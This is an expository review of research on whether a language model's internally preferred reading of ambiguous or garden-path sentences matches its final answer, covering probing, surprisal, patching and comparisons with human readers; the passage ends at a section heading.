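# When a language model's preferred reading of an ambiguous prompt differs from its final answer

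## Readings, parses and answers in a language model

The sentence "I saw the man with the telescope" is ambiguous. The speaker either used a telescope to see the man or saw a man who had one. Suppose someone gives the sentence to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then asks, "Who had the telescope?" The reply "the man" fits the second meaning, but the model's processing of the sentence may not have favoured that meaning before the question came. Researchers can measure this preference separately from the answer, and the two sometimes differ.

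It helps to distinguish the readings that the sentence allows, the reading that the model's processing favours, and the reading that its answer implies. English grammar and general knowledge determine which readings the sentence allows. The favoured reading and the answer's reading have to be measured, with different methods for each.

A reading is one of the meanings that an ambiguous input allows. A parse is a grammatical structure assigned to a sentence. In the telescope case, the two readings come from two parses, because "with the telescope" can attach to either the verb "saw" or the noun "man". A substitution test, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Ambiguity* applies to a sentence about a pirate, shows the difference. If the phrase belongs to the noun, "him" can replace all of "the man with the telescope", giving "I saw him." If the phrase belongs to the verb, "him" replaces only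 "the man", giving "I saw him with the telescope." Linguists call attachment to the verb high and attachment to the noun low, after their positions in a tree diagram of the sentence.

A sentence can have more parses than plausible readings. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares a telescope sentence with "The man saw the woman with the dress." The grammar allows both attachments in each sentence, but nobody uses a dress to see, so the second has only one plausible reading. This depends on context, and the paper points out that a dress-shaped telescope would make the other reading plausible too.

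A model may also lack one of the readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) discusses a question about *The Jungle Book* whose correct answer differs between two films. A model that has learned about only the 2016 film has one answer to give, Scarlett Johansson. A model that has learned about both films commits to one interpretation when it gives a single answer. If that answer is also Scarlett Johansson, the two replies look identical, but only the second model could have an internal preference for the other film.

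### Temporary and global ambiguity

Whether a mismatch is a mistake depends on the kind of ambiguity. Three sentences that *Parsers and Grammars* takes from reading experiments show the contrast. In "The son of the princess who scratched himself in public was terribly humiliated", the word "who" could refer to the son or to the princess until "himself" settles the matter in favour of the son. With "herself" in its place, it was the princess. These are temporary ambiguities: later words in the sentence resolve them. If "the maid of the princess" replaces "the son of the princess", however, "herself" fits both women, and the ambiguity is still there at the full stop. That is a global ambiguity. A garden-path sentence is a temporary ambiguity with a trap in it. Its opening suggests a parse that later words rule out, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell", where most people take "raced" for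 the main verb until "fell" leaves no room for it. (The horse that someone raced past the barn is the one that fell.)

A temporary ambiguity has one correct answer, so anyone who reads "himself" and still says that the princess scratched herself is wrong. The telescope sentence on its own has two defensible answers, "the man" and "the speaker", so a model, like a person, can favour one reading internally and answer with the other without making an error. *Multilingual capabilities of GPT* cites a well-known sentence of this type, "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", and notes that it has no correct resolution, though readers still tend to pick one of the two nouns.

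### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and only a few parts of the design matter for what follows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of such models, give the standard account. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a vector. It adds to it:

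$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + f^l$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the layer's attention block adds, and $f^l$ is what its feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) adds. The running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can separate its terms and estimate how much a given component contributed to the output.

Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens in the text and adds in a weighted mix of their information. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so the model computes its vectors for "saw" and "man" without access to "with the telescope". Later words cannot change those vectors, so if a late word overturns an early parse, any revision has to happen in the vectors at that word or after it. Similarly, the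 question "Who had the telescope?" can affect the vectors for the sentence only if it comes before the sentence.

At the last token, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix and so gets a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "man" has a logit 2 higher than "speaker", the model makes "man" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "speaker". The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

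A model that replies "the man" may have given that reply a probability of 0.95 or of 0.51, and with random draws it may reply differently the next time, so one reply is weak evidence. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, presented every test item to ChatGPT and to the open model Vicuna 1,000 times. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the interpretations that models chose across 50 translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, most models strongly favored a single interpretation. A preference measured in the raw model may therefore not hold in the tuned one, so comparing a preference with an answer requires taking both from the same model.

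### Ways to look for a preferred reading

The preferred reading is whichever reading a stated measure of the model's processing favours. Researchers mostly use six tools to measure it, and these tools support quite different conclusions.

The simplest measure is continuation probability, the probability that the model gives to next words that fit one reading. After "I saw the man with the telescope", a researcher might compare the probabilities of "He put it down" and "I put it down". Tests of grammar use the same logic. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on transformers' syntactic knowledge, gives the example that a well-trained model should assign "themselves" a higher probability than "herself" after "Many girls insulted". The comparison shows which words are more probable under the model, but not why. In the telescope example,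 "He" may simply be a more common way to start the next sentence.

Where the continuation begins also matters. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) has the model Gemma 2 supply the phrase itself, with two unambiguous options that the earlier text makes plausible. That measures what the model expects before any ambiguous phrase has appeared, which is a different thing from how it takes a phrase that is already there. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, work with the complete sentence. They write both readings out as logical formulas, one in which the telescope is the instrument of the seeing and one in which somebody has it, and compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two. Each formula gets the probability $\hat{p}$ of its least probable token, and the share of the first is

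$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{\hat{p}_1}{\hat{p}_1 + \hat{p}_2}$$

If the two values were 0.02 and 0.01, the first reading would score two thirds. That looks like a clear preference, even though both formulas contain a token to which the model assigned a very low probability.

Surprisal is the same kind of probability on another scale: $-\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text})$. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Surprisal is useful for temporary ambiguities. If the model favours the princess as the one who scratched after reading "The son of the princess who scratched", "himself" will have higher surprisal than "herself". Rare or clumsy words also have high surprisal, so researchers compare matched sentences. A spike at one word doesn't show whether the model then revised its reading. Surprisal is also not much help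 with the bare telescope sentence, because no word settles which reading is right.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. If a probe can predict a sentence's attachment from the vector at "telescope", then that vector contains information about attachment. But Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. For ambiguity, this is the most important caution about these tools.

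Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on 142 variants of the telescope sentence to tell ambiguous from unambiguous ones in Llama-3 and Gemma, open models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.9 or more from layer 5 onwards at the last noun and the final punctuation mark. They reached 0.85 to 0.90 from layer 12 at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. But when the researchers asked the models whether sentences were ambiguous, using the larger set of syntactic items, average accuracy was close to chance, at 0.46 for Llama-3 and 0.53 for Gemma.

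There are two reasons not to conclude that the models knew and failed to tell. First, the probes detected whether a sentence was ambiguous, not which reading the model favoured. Second, in the printed examples, the ambiguous variants end in words like "binoculars" and the unambiguous ones in words like "book", so a probe could do very well on such material by detecting only whether the last noun names something to look through.

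Research on syntax more generally also shows a gap between the information probes find in a model and how the model behaves. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether models with better probe scores were also better at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Over the whole benchmark, they found no statistically significant relationship for any of the three kinds. On hard items, they also compared whether the probe found the one grammatical link that decided the item with whether the model got that item right. The two outcomes agreed 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which is about what two unrelated and evenly split outcomes would give. Graichen and colleagues found a hint of the same gap in the wider literature. In 85 per cent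 of the 147 probing-based studies they checked, researchers recovered syntactic information, with no substantial differences between grammatical phenomena, while the models' behaviour varied clearly from one phenomenon to the next.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring words. Applied just before the answer to "Who had the telescope?", it could show "speaker" ahead of "man" at layer 10 and behind it at layer 25. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from Wendler and colleagues, in which the middle layers of multilingual models favored English concepts before the last layers shifted to the language of the reply. The method assumes that intermediate vectors are already in the same form as final-layer vectors. The list of words may be misleading where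 they are not, and it is only correlational evidence in any case.

A feature here is a direction in the model's activations (its internal vectors) that responds to a recognisable property, such as "this noun is the object of the verb". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few directions. It selects these from a learned dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions. The features can be very easy to interpret, but people supply the labels, the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and broad features sometimes absorb narrower ones. A feature for one parse may also be active without affecting the answer.

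A causal intervention addresses that last doubt. The researcher changes an internal state during processing and measures how much the output changes. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average, while patching copies in a state from a different run. For instance, one could take the vector at "telescope" from a text in which the man had just bought a telescope and insert it into a run on the sentence alone. If the probability of the answer "the man" rises, the copied state can influence the answer.

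In a third version, steering, the researcher adds a direction to the vectors. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) computed a direction from pairs of ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites by subtracting the average vector of the clear ones from that of the ambiguous ones. They added or subtracted this direction while models judged whether a sentence was ambiguous, and tracked $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. Steering moved this score more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, most of all in the lower-middle layers, though they call the effect weak. In one example, they asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. With the direction added, the model mentioned that the title had belonged to different people, and with the direction subtracted, it denied any ambiguity. Nikas and colleagues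 rightly do not claim to have found *the* representation of ambiguity. An intervention shows that a state can change the output, but it can also put the model into a condition that ordinary text never produces, and then the effect may reveal little about ordinary processing. Intervention is still the strongest evidence of the six, and researchers use it too seldom. Graichen and colleagues report that 19 per cent of the work in their review was interventional.

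### Divergence between two measures

Agarwal and colleagues have to infer a parse tree from a transformer's vectors because the model doesn't store one explicitly. One of their probes learns to map the vectors so that distances between words resemble distances in a tree, and an algorithm then draws the tree that best fits. The result therefore depends on both the model and the probe. They also compare the probe with the model's sentence probabilities. Both are respectable measures of syntactic processing, but they disagree even before anyone asks the model a question, which makes it awkward to speak of "the model's parse".

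Divergence therefore needs a definition that mentions its measures. For a sentence $s$ and a question $q$, let $M(s)$ be the reading that a measure $M$ of the processing favours, and let $A(s,q)$ be the reading that the final answer fits. There is a divergence when

$$M(s) \neq A(s,q)$$

A claim of divergence is complete only if it specifies the model, the measure and the question. An invented example is that a certain model gave "I put it down" 70 per cent of the probability split between the two continuations, but answered "the man" in 80 of 100 runs. The divergence may disappear if the question changes or a probe replaces the continuations, and the two results would not contradict each other. A reply that mentions both readings is not a divergence under this definition, because it does not fit only one of them.

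The model may also have no preferred reading for its answer to differ from. In experiments that *Parsers and Grammars* reviews, people read globally ambiguous sentences like the one about the maid faster than the clear versions when the questions afterwards were superficial. When the questions concerned the ambiguity itself, most of that advantage disappeared. *Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers' Syntactic Processing* concludes that readers in one such experiment attached the ambiguous clause only when the question required it. Transformers may not behave the same way, but a measure that splits 52 to 48 between the readings before the question is weak grounds for saying that the model prefers one.

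### What could produce a divergence

One possibility is that the components that carry information about the parse and guide next-word prediction are largely separate from those that produce answers to questions. If so, intervening on the parse should change the model's continuations but leave its answer mostly unchanged.

A less drastic explanation would be that the model uses context late. Early layers might represent the most common sense of a word or the most common attachment, and the surrounding text might change this only in later layers. A probe or logit lens at layer 8 would then detect a preference that the model has dropped by the time it answers. The disagreement should shrink as the measurement moves towards the last layer. Word order can have a similar effect, because the causal mask prevents early tokens from carrying information about later ones.

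The wording of the prompt may also be responsible. "Who had the telescope?", "Did the man have the telescope?" and "Is this sentence ambiguous?" are different tasks, and the last is a metalinguistic prompt, one that asks for a judgment about a piece of language. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu and Levy on how prompting can underestimate a model's abilities, since the model has to understand the prompt and fit its answer to the required format as well as solve the problem. If wording is the cause, paraphrasing the question should change the answer but not the measured preference for one reading of the sentence.

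The preferred reading and the final answer may also differ because the model weighed several readings rationally, in which case both are reasonable. Suppose that, from the sentence alone, a model assigns odds of 7 to 3 that the speaker rather than the man had the telescope, and that the rest of the text is four times as probable if the man had it. By Bayes' rule the odds become 7 to 12, so "the man" is now the better answer, with a probability of about 63 per cent.

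Finally, a model may have a response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. When Karamolegkou and colleagues examined Gemma's relatively good score on syntactic ambiguity, they found that it had answered yes to almost every question, though about half the correct answers were yes. A model with this bias will answer yes when asked whether the man had the telescope, and also when asked whether the speaker had it, so one of the two answers must conflict with whichever reading its processing favoured.

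## Comprehension questions after garden-path sentences

People sometimes answer questions about a garden-path sentence from a reading that the sentence has already ruled out. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) showed this with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", but it is the only possible subject of "ran", so the sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting. Readers in the study understood that the deer ran into the woods, but many of them also reported, with confidence, that the man had hunted it. Most researchers had assumed that a reader either revises the first reading completely or gets no coherent meaning from the sentence.

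In each of the first two experiments, 36 students read 42 such sentences among 92 fillers. After each sentence, they answered a yes-or-no question and rated their confidence. One group saw the words one at a time. The other read whole sentences at their own pace, to test whether the first group's errors came from forgetting words they could no longer see.

A "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" could also be a reasonable guess, since the sentence mentions both a man hunting and a deer. The experiments therefore included a control, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", in which the verb already has an object. Christianson and colleagues also lengthened the misleading stretch ("the deer that was brown and graceful") or made the hunt implausible by having the deer pace in a zoo. Both changes affected how often readers revised fully. The effect of length is stronger evidence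 against guessing, because a guess about hunters should not depend on how long the reader spent on the wrong parse. Later experiments used verbs like "dress". "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" means that Anna dressed herself, which leaves little room for such a guess, yet readers still often believed that she had dressed the baby.

*Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which reused 24 of the sentences, puts the rate of wrong "yes" answers at about 60 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the time, readers correctly confirmed that the deer ran. In the final experiment, accuracy on the question about the misreading was 35.4 per cent without a comma after the first verb and 73.4 per cent with one. The ambiguity therefore accounts for a large share of the errors, but over a quarter of the answers were wrong even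 when a comma removed it.

Readers who answer wrongly may still have the right parse. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tested this by tracking eye movements in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*. One of their sentences begins "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself", and another version replaces "David's father" with "David's mother". Readers can notice that "himself" clashes with "David's mother" only if they have made her the subject of "gave". As Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023) describe the result in *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, readers had built the correct structure by the time they reached the pronoun. If so, a human reader's final parse can also favour one reading while the answer fits another.

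### Three constructions

Linguists name garden-path constructions after the two parses that compete. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, use the three standard ones:

- **NP/Z**, for noun phrase or zero complement. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the verb "hunted" seems to have a noun phrase as its object and turns out to have nothing.
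- **NP/S**, for noun phrase or sentence. In "The girl knew the answer was wrong all along", what the girl knew seems to be "the answer" and turns out to be a whole clause.
- **MV/RR**, for main verb or reduced relative. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", "raced" belongs to a relative clause that has lost its "that was".

Comprehension questions work best with NP/Z sentences, because the wrong parse adds an event that the sentence never describes. They are less useful for the NP/S example, because someone who knew that the answer was wrong may well have known the answer. A "yes" to "Did the girl know the answer?" is therefore weak evidence of the wrong parse.

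### Answers and probes in older models

Irwin and colleagues tested MV/RR sentences on four BERT-family models from 2018 and 2019. These masked language models learn by filling in hidden words. They process the whole text at once, so later words can change the vectors of earlier ones. The versions in this study answered questions by selecting a stretch of the text.

The test used 40 sets of sentences. In a typical garden-path sentence, "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", somebody tossed the ball to the player. Adding "who was" after "the player" removes the ambiguity. On questions about what the subject did in the main clause, BERT-large was right for 2.5 per cent of the garden-path sentences and 87.5 per cent of the unambiguous versions. The smaller BERT-base went from 30 to 80 per cent, and the 74 people who answered the same kinds of question went from 32.3 to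 84.2 per cent. Like people, the models did much worse on the garden-path sentences, but they made different errors. They often repeated the entire sentence or an arbitrary piece of it, which people never did. Such answers fit the initial misreading no better than the correct reading.

In the same study, Irwin and colleagues also trained probes to detect from a noun's vector whether the noun was the agent of an action or its goal, which in this sentence means the recipient of the ball. In the correct parse, the player is a goal. The probe for BERT-base gave this role a probability of 0.099 in the trap sentences and 0.110 in the clear ones. For BERT-large, the probabilities were 0.102 and 0.108. The extra words thus raised accuracy on the main-clause question by 50 and 85 percentage points but barely changed the probabilities from the probes.

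The probe is weak evidence for this seemingly dramatic divergence. It identified goals correctly about three quarters of the time on ordinary sentences, where chance was 50 per cent, and the garden-path test had only 24 sentences per condition. In both BERT models it also rated the first noun a very likely agent in every type of sentence, which suggests that it relied partly on word order. The choice of comprehension question matters too. The question closest to what the probe tested asked what happened to the player, and accuracy on it fell when "who was" was included, from 72.5 to 62.5 per cent in BERT-base and from 82.5 to 80 in BERT-large. But "tossed the ball" could be the selected answer on either reading, so this question can't settle whether the divergence is real.

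Li and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison, using NP/Z sentences and four older models: GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa-large. They cut each of the 24 sentences into five chunks and, after every chunk, compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the question about the misreading. All four models still favoured "yes" after "ran" appeared. With a comma after the first verb, three of the models became significantly more accurate, but only LLaMA-2 switched to the correct interpretation overall.

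Response bias could explain part of this. In preliminary tests, every model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the deer ran. A model that answers "yes" to everything would get that question right and the question about hunting wrong without parsing the sentence. The effect of the comma is better evidence that parsing matters, because a pure bias toward "yes" would produce the same answers with or without the comma.

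To extract the parse, Li and colleagues used a probe like the one in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, which builds a tree from the distances between word vectors. They had the resources to train it only for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large. Without the comma, the extracted tree had shifted to the correct structure by the end of the sentence in 4 of 24 cases for GPT-2 and 11 of 24 for RoBERTa-large. With the comma, the counts rose to 12 and 15.

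In the totals, the models' answers and trees agreed only loosely. The comma helped GPT-2 on both measures. RoBERTa-large recovered the correct tree more often than GPT-2, but its answers were the least human-like of the four models. LLaMA-2 gave the most human-like answers but was not probed. Li and colleagues do not report whether the sentences with a corrected tree were also the ones answered correctly, and a claim that trees and answers diverge needs that comparison. Their summary table compares the models' trees with people's answers, and lists RoBERTa-large's 45.83 per cent as comparable to the human 35.4 per cent. These percentages measure different things, since people can apparently have the right tree and still give the wrong answer.

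GPT-2's low count also has a technical reason. GPT-2 is a causal model that reads from left to right, so the distance between its vectors for "hunted" and "deer" is fixed before it reads "ran". The algorithm that draws the tree will drop the link between these two words only if a route through later words connects them and every step in it is shorter than that distance. RoBERTa-large, by contrast, recomputes all its vectors whenever a chunk is added. The probe may therefore understate revision in GPT-2.

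### People and models on the same questions

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) make the broadest comparison of answers. They wrote or adapted 69 sets of NP/Z sentences. Each garden-path sentence had a partner with the main clause first, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." In 45 sets, they also replaced the noun with an implausible object of the verb, for example replacing the deer with a child. The other 24 sets used verbs that are complete without an object, like "wash", where "the boy washed" means that he washed himself.

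Each participant read one sentence, word by word, and answered one question about it. Ten people answered each of the 456 combinations of sentence and question. Participants were right 95.4 per cent of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" On questions about the misreading, they averaged 37.0 per cent across both the garden-path and the plain-order sentences.

The models came from the GPT, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, none later than 2024. Each received a few worked examples and then the full sentence with its question. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent on the questions about the misreading, twice the human score but far from perfect for a system that has the whole text available. The averages hide a good deal, however. These are the mean probabilities of the correct answer for four of the models in Amouyal and colleagues:

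| Model | Plausible object: trap | Plausible object: plain order | Implausible object: trap | Implausible object: plain order | "Wash"-type verb: trap | "Wash"-type verb: plain order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| o1-preview | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

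When the object is plausible, GPT-4 fails on both garden-path sentences and their plain versions. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" gives no reason to parse "the deer" as an object, yet when asked whether the man hunted the deer, GPT-4 gave the correct "no" a probability of only 0.16. An abandoned parse cannot explain this error. The model probably made the reasonable guess that the man was hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues note that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", although they count "yes" as an error. o1-preview did better on the garden-path sentences than on the plain versions. People did worse on the garden-path sentences, but with plausible objects the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and plausibility had a larger effect than syntax.

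The "wash" sentences are the cleaner test because their plain versions are easy. GPT-4's drop from 0.83 to 0.22 must therefore have something to do with the order of the clauses. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, dropped only from 0.99 to 0.92, so it rarely made this kind of error. Most of its remaining errors were on plausible objects, where "yes" is at least defensible.

To check the answers, Amouyal and colleagues also asked the language models to split each sentence into two simpler ones. The correct split of the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models split more than 90 per cent of the plain-order sentences correctly, whatever the type of object. These include the sentences that drew so many wrong "yes" answers. This success is weak evidence that the models parsed the sentences correctly, because a model could split a plain-order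 sentence just by cutting it at "while". But it is consistent with the view that the models gave those wrong answers without misparsing the sentences. Every model did worse at splitting the garden-path sentences.

The study uses AUC to measure how well the two tasks agreed on individual sentences. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gave the correct answer a higher probability on a sentence it split correctly than on one it split wrongly, and 0.5 would mean no relation. It averaged 0.696 across models and ranged from 0.595 to 0.774. Amouyal and colleagues call this strong prediction, but it seems moderate, since about three in ten such pairs went the other way. Both tasks measure outputs, so when they disagree, neither shows which reading the model's processing favoured.

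The image test used a different system, the image generator Dall-e-3. It drew a boy washing a dog when given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but drew the scene correctly when the clauses were reversed. Amouyal and colleagues sorted the pictures by hand and found misreadings more often for garden-path sentences than for plain ones, and more often for plausible objects than for implausible ones. This supports the claim that the sentences are confusing in general, but it can't validate the answers of GPT-4 or Llama, because neither model made the pictures.

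Later work has extended the comparison to more structures but includes few commercial systems. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) covers many models but only one closed-source family, and none from Anthropic or Google. The table above is not a reliable description of the systems people use in late 2026, especially since o1-preview was already far ahead of GPT-4.

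### Larger models and the typing-error explanation

A drawback of comprehension questions is that the model must also understand the question. Cao and Schuler (2025) avoided them in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?* by having models finish sentences instead. One of their 30 prefixes is "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" looks like what the householder said. The next words, "that the bill", fit only if those earlier words are a relative clause identifying the builder as the one the householder had arranged to pay. "That the bill" begins what the householder told him, which the model must complete.

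A model that has revised its parse should continue with something like "was fair", while one that still treats "the bill" as the thing to pay might continue with "in two weeks", which leaves the sentence ungrammatical. Cao and Schuler sampled 50 completions for each prefix from models of different sizes in five families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2). They used an automatic parser to check whether "the bill" had become the subject of a clause. In a check of 100 completions, the parser was right about 98.

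The share of grammatical completions fell as model size increased. To test the trend, Cao and Schuler shuffled the completions among the models 10,000 times and rarely saw so steep a decline (p < 0.005). They conclude that larger models are worse at resolving temporary ambiguity.

Their second experiment suggests a different interpretation. They removed the part of each sentence that made a correct parse possible, leaving prefixes with no grammatical completion, such as "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill". Larger models tended to continue as if "that" were a typo, with endings like "to the landlord". Smaller models tended to start a new clause at "the bill", as if the beginning of the sentence weren't there.

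This undermines the smaller models' good scores in the first experiment. "That the bill" on its own looks like the start of a clause, so a model that mostly uses the last few words will produce a grammatical ending without having revised its earlier reading. The larger models kept using the earlier context and discounted the word that conflicted with it. This is sensible for a reader who allows that texts contain mistakes, which linguists call noisy-channel interpretation. Some of the prefixes look as if they contain mistakes, such as the one with "he had been baked a cake for that the party".

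In a third experiment, Cao and Schuler compared the probabilities that models gave to two endings of the same sentence. One example begins "David's father told the builder that David's mother had arranged to pay", continues with the bills being fair, and ends with "and was proud of himself" or "herself". On the correct parse, the father was proud, so "himself" should be more probable. Across 72 such pairs, larger models again did worse, but the evidence for the trend was weak (p < 0.1, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The two Llama-2 models also did about as well as the smaller GPT-2 and OPT models. Cao and Schuler say the trend might reverse in models larger than the ones they tested, the newest of which date from 2023.

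All three experiments measure processing through probabilities and include no comprehension questions, so they can't by themselves show a divergence between a model's preferred reading and its final answer. But they show that a model can respond to a disambiguating word in a third way, by treating it as noise. A question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" doesn't separate that response from a failure to revise, because both lead to "yes".

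### What a jump in surprisal measures

Researchers have most often studied garden-path sentences by measuring surprisal at the disambiguating word. Baitalik and Datta did this for 100 garden-path sentences, each paired with a matched control. In causal models, surprisal at that word was 6.18 higher on average in NP/Z garden-path sentences than in their controls. This makes the word about 72 times less probable if surprisal was measured in bits, and even less probable if it was measured in nats. The increases were much smaller for NP/S and MV/RR sentences. The causal results come only from GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, because two other causal models failed the study's checks for scoring errors.

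The three masked models showed an average NP/Z jump of 2.51, but RoBERTa-base reached 4.33 while DeBERTa-v3-base showed no effect (−0.15). Baitalik and Datta warn against comparing causal and masked models on one scale. A causal model's surprisal for "ran" depends only on the words before it, whereas a masked model predicts the hidden word from the words on both sides. Seeing "into the woods" after the gap gives the masked model good evidence that a verb belongs there, so a smaller jump may reflect that help rather than better parsing.

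Even a large jump doesn't show that a causal model reinterpreted the sentence, because the model computes its probability for "ran" from the vector at "deer", before it has processed "ran". The jump therefore measures how much probability the model gave to other words. It can be the same whether the model then revises its parse completely or not at all.

Baitalik and Datta also added up the excess surprisal over the words after "ran", which is a better measure of revision because the model conditions those probabilities on "ran". But later words might be surprising because the revision is incomplete or because the whole sentence resembles an error. Li and colleagues' results suggest that surprisal and answers can indicate different readings. With the comma in place, LLaMA-2's surprisal still rose at the second verb, even though its answers moved to the correct reading.

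Surprisal doesn't fully account for human difficulty either. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) cites an average surprisal difference of about 4 bits in GPT-2 for one garden-path construction, which makes the disambiguating words about 16 times less probable than in the unambiguous version. The paper concludes that surprisal from the models tested cannot explain all of the slowdown people show at such words. Readers may spend part of the extra time revising their first reading, which surprisal at those words doesn't measure.

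### The abandoned reading in later text

One way to study what happens after the disambiguating word is to measure how a garden-path sentence influences the next sentence. In people, the abandoned parse carries over. Participants in a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6 per cent of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1 per cent of the time after a version with a comma. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, adapted the method to 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. These models are generally newer than those in the earlier probe studies, but they are not the leading systems of 2026.

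After a sentence about the man and the deer, Ding compares two continuations that contain the same words:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

A higher $L$ means a stronger preference for making the baby the object. The missing comma in the first sentence could raise $L$ by itself, as could the verb "hunted", which often takes an object. So Ding runs four versions, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma, and computes

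$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted, comma}} - L_{\text{slept, comma}})$$

$A$ measures the effect that appears only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object, the two conditions that create the garden path. It was positive in all 22 models of the main experiment and averaged 0.72 in natural-log units, which means the odds of an object roughly doubled. This is 76 per cent of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer. Ding also sampled free completions from 12 models, and the garden path raised the share with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

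When Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object, about two thirds of the effect disappeared, so a habit of leaving out commas would not explain most of it. The word sequence "hunted the deer" is harder to rule out as a cause. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the grammar rules out the deer as object from the start. This version produced a median of only 12 per cent of the garden-path effect, but 45 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. In the stronger models, part of what looks like an abandoned parse may therefore come from the adjacent words alone.

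Ding next used patching to locate the effect. Replacing the vectors of "the deer", which the model computed before it processed "ran", removed almost all of the effect in the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The vectors after "ran" encoded the revised structure. Both analyses are therefore present at different positions once the sentence is over, and which one influences the processing of a later word depends on which positions the model attends to.

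The choice of measure also affects which reading counts as preferred. When Ding measured surprisal at the disambiguating word of a second garden-path sentence, the average effect was close to zero and its sign varied between models. A more surprising disambiguation in the first sentence shifted the measure towards the corrected structure, offsetting the influence of the abandoned one. For the same model and sentence, continuations can favour the abandoned reading while surprisal favours neither.

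These results suggest how a model could revise its parse and still answer "yes". The question comes after the sentence, so the model can use the old vectors for "the deer" when it answers. However, the patching experiments only concern continuations. A direct test would replace the old vectors and then ask whether the man hunted the deer. The result might differ from the one for continuations, since Ding cites work by Hanna and Mueller in which the components that answered comprehension questions made little use of the features for the parse.

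## The features behind the parse and the answer in Gemma 2

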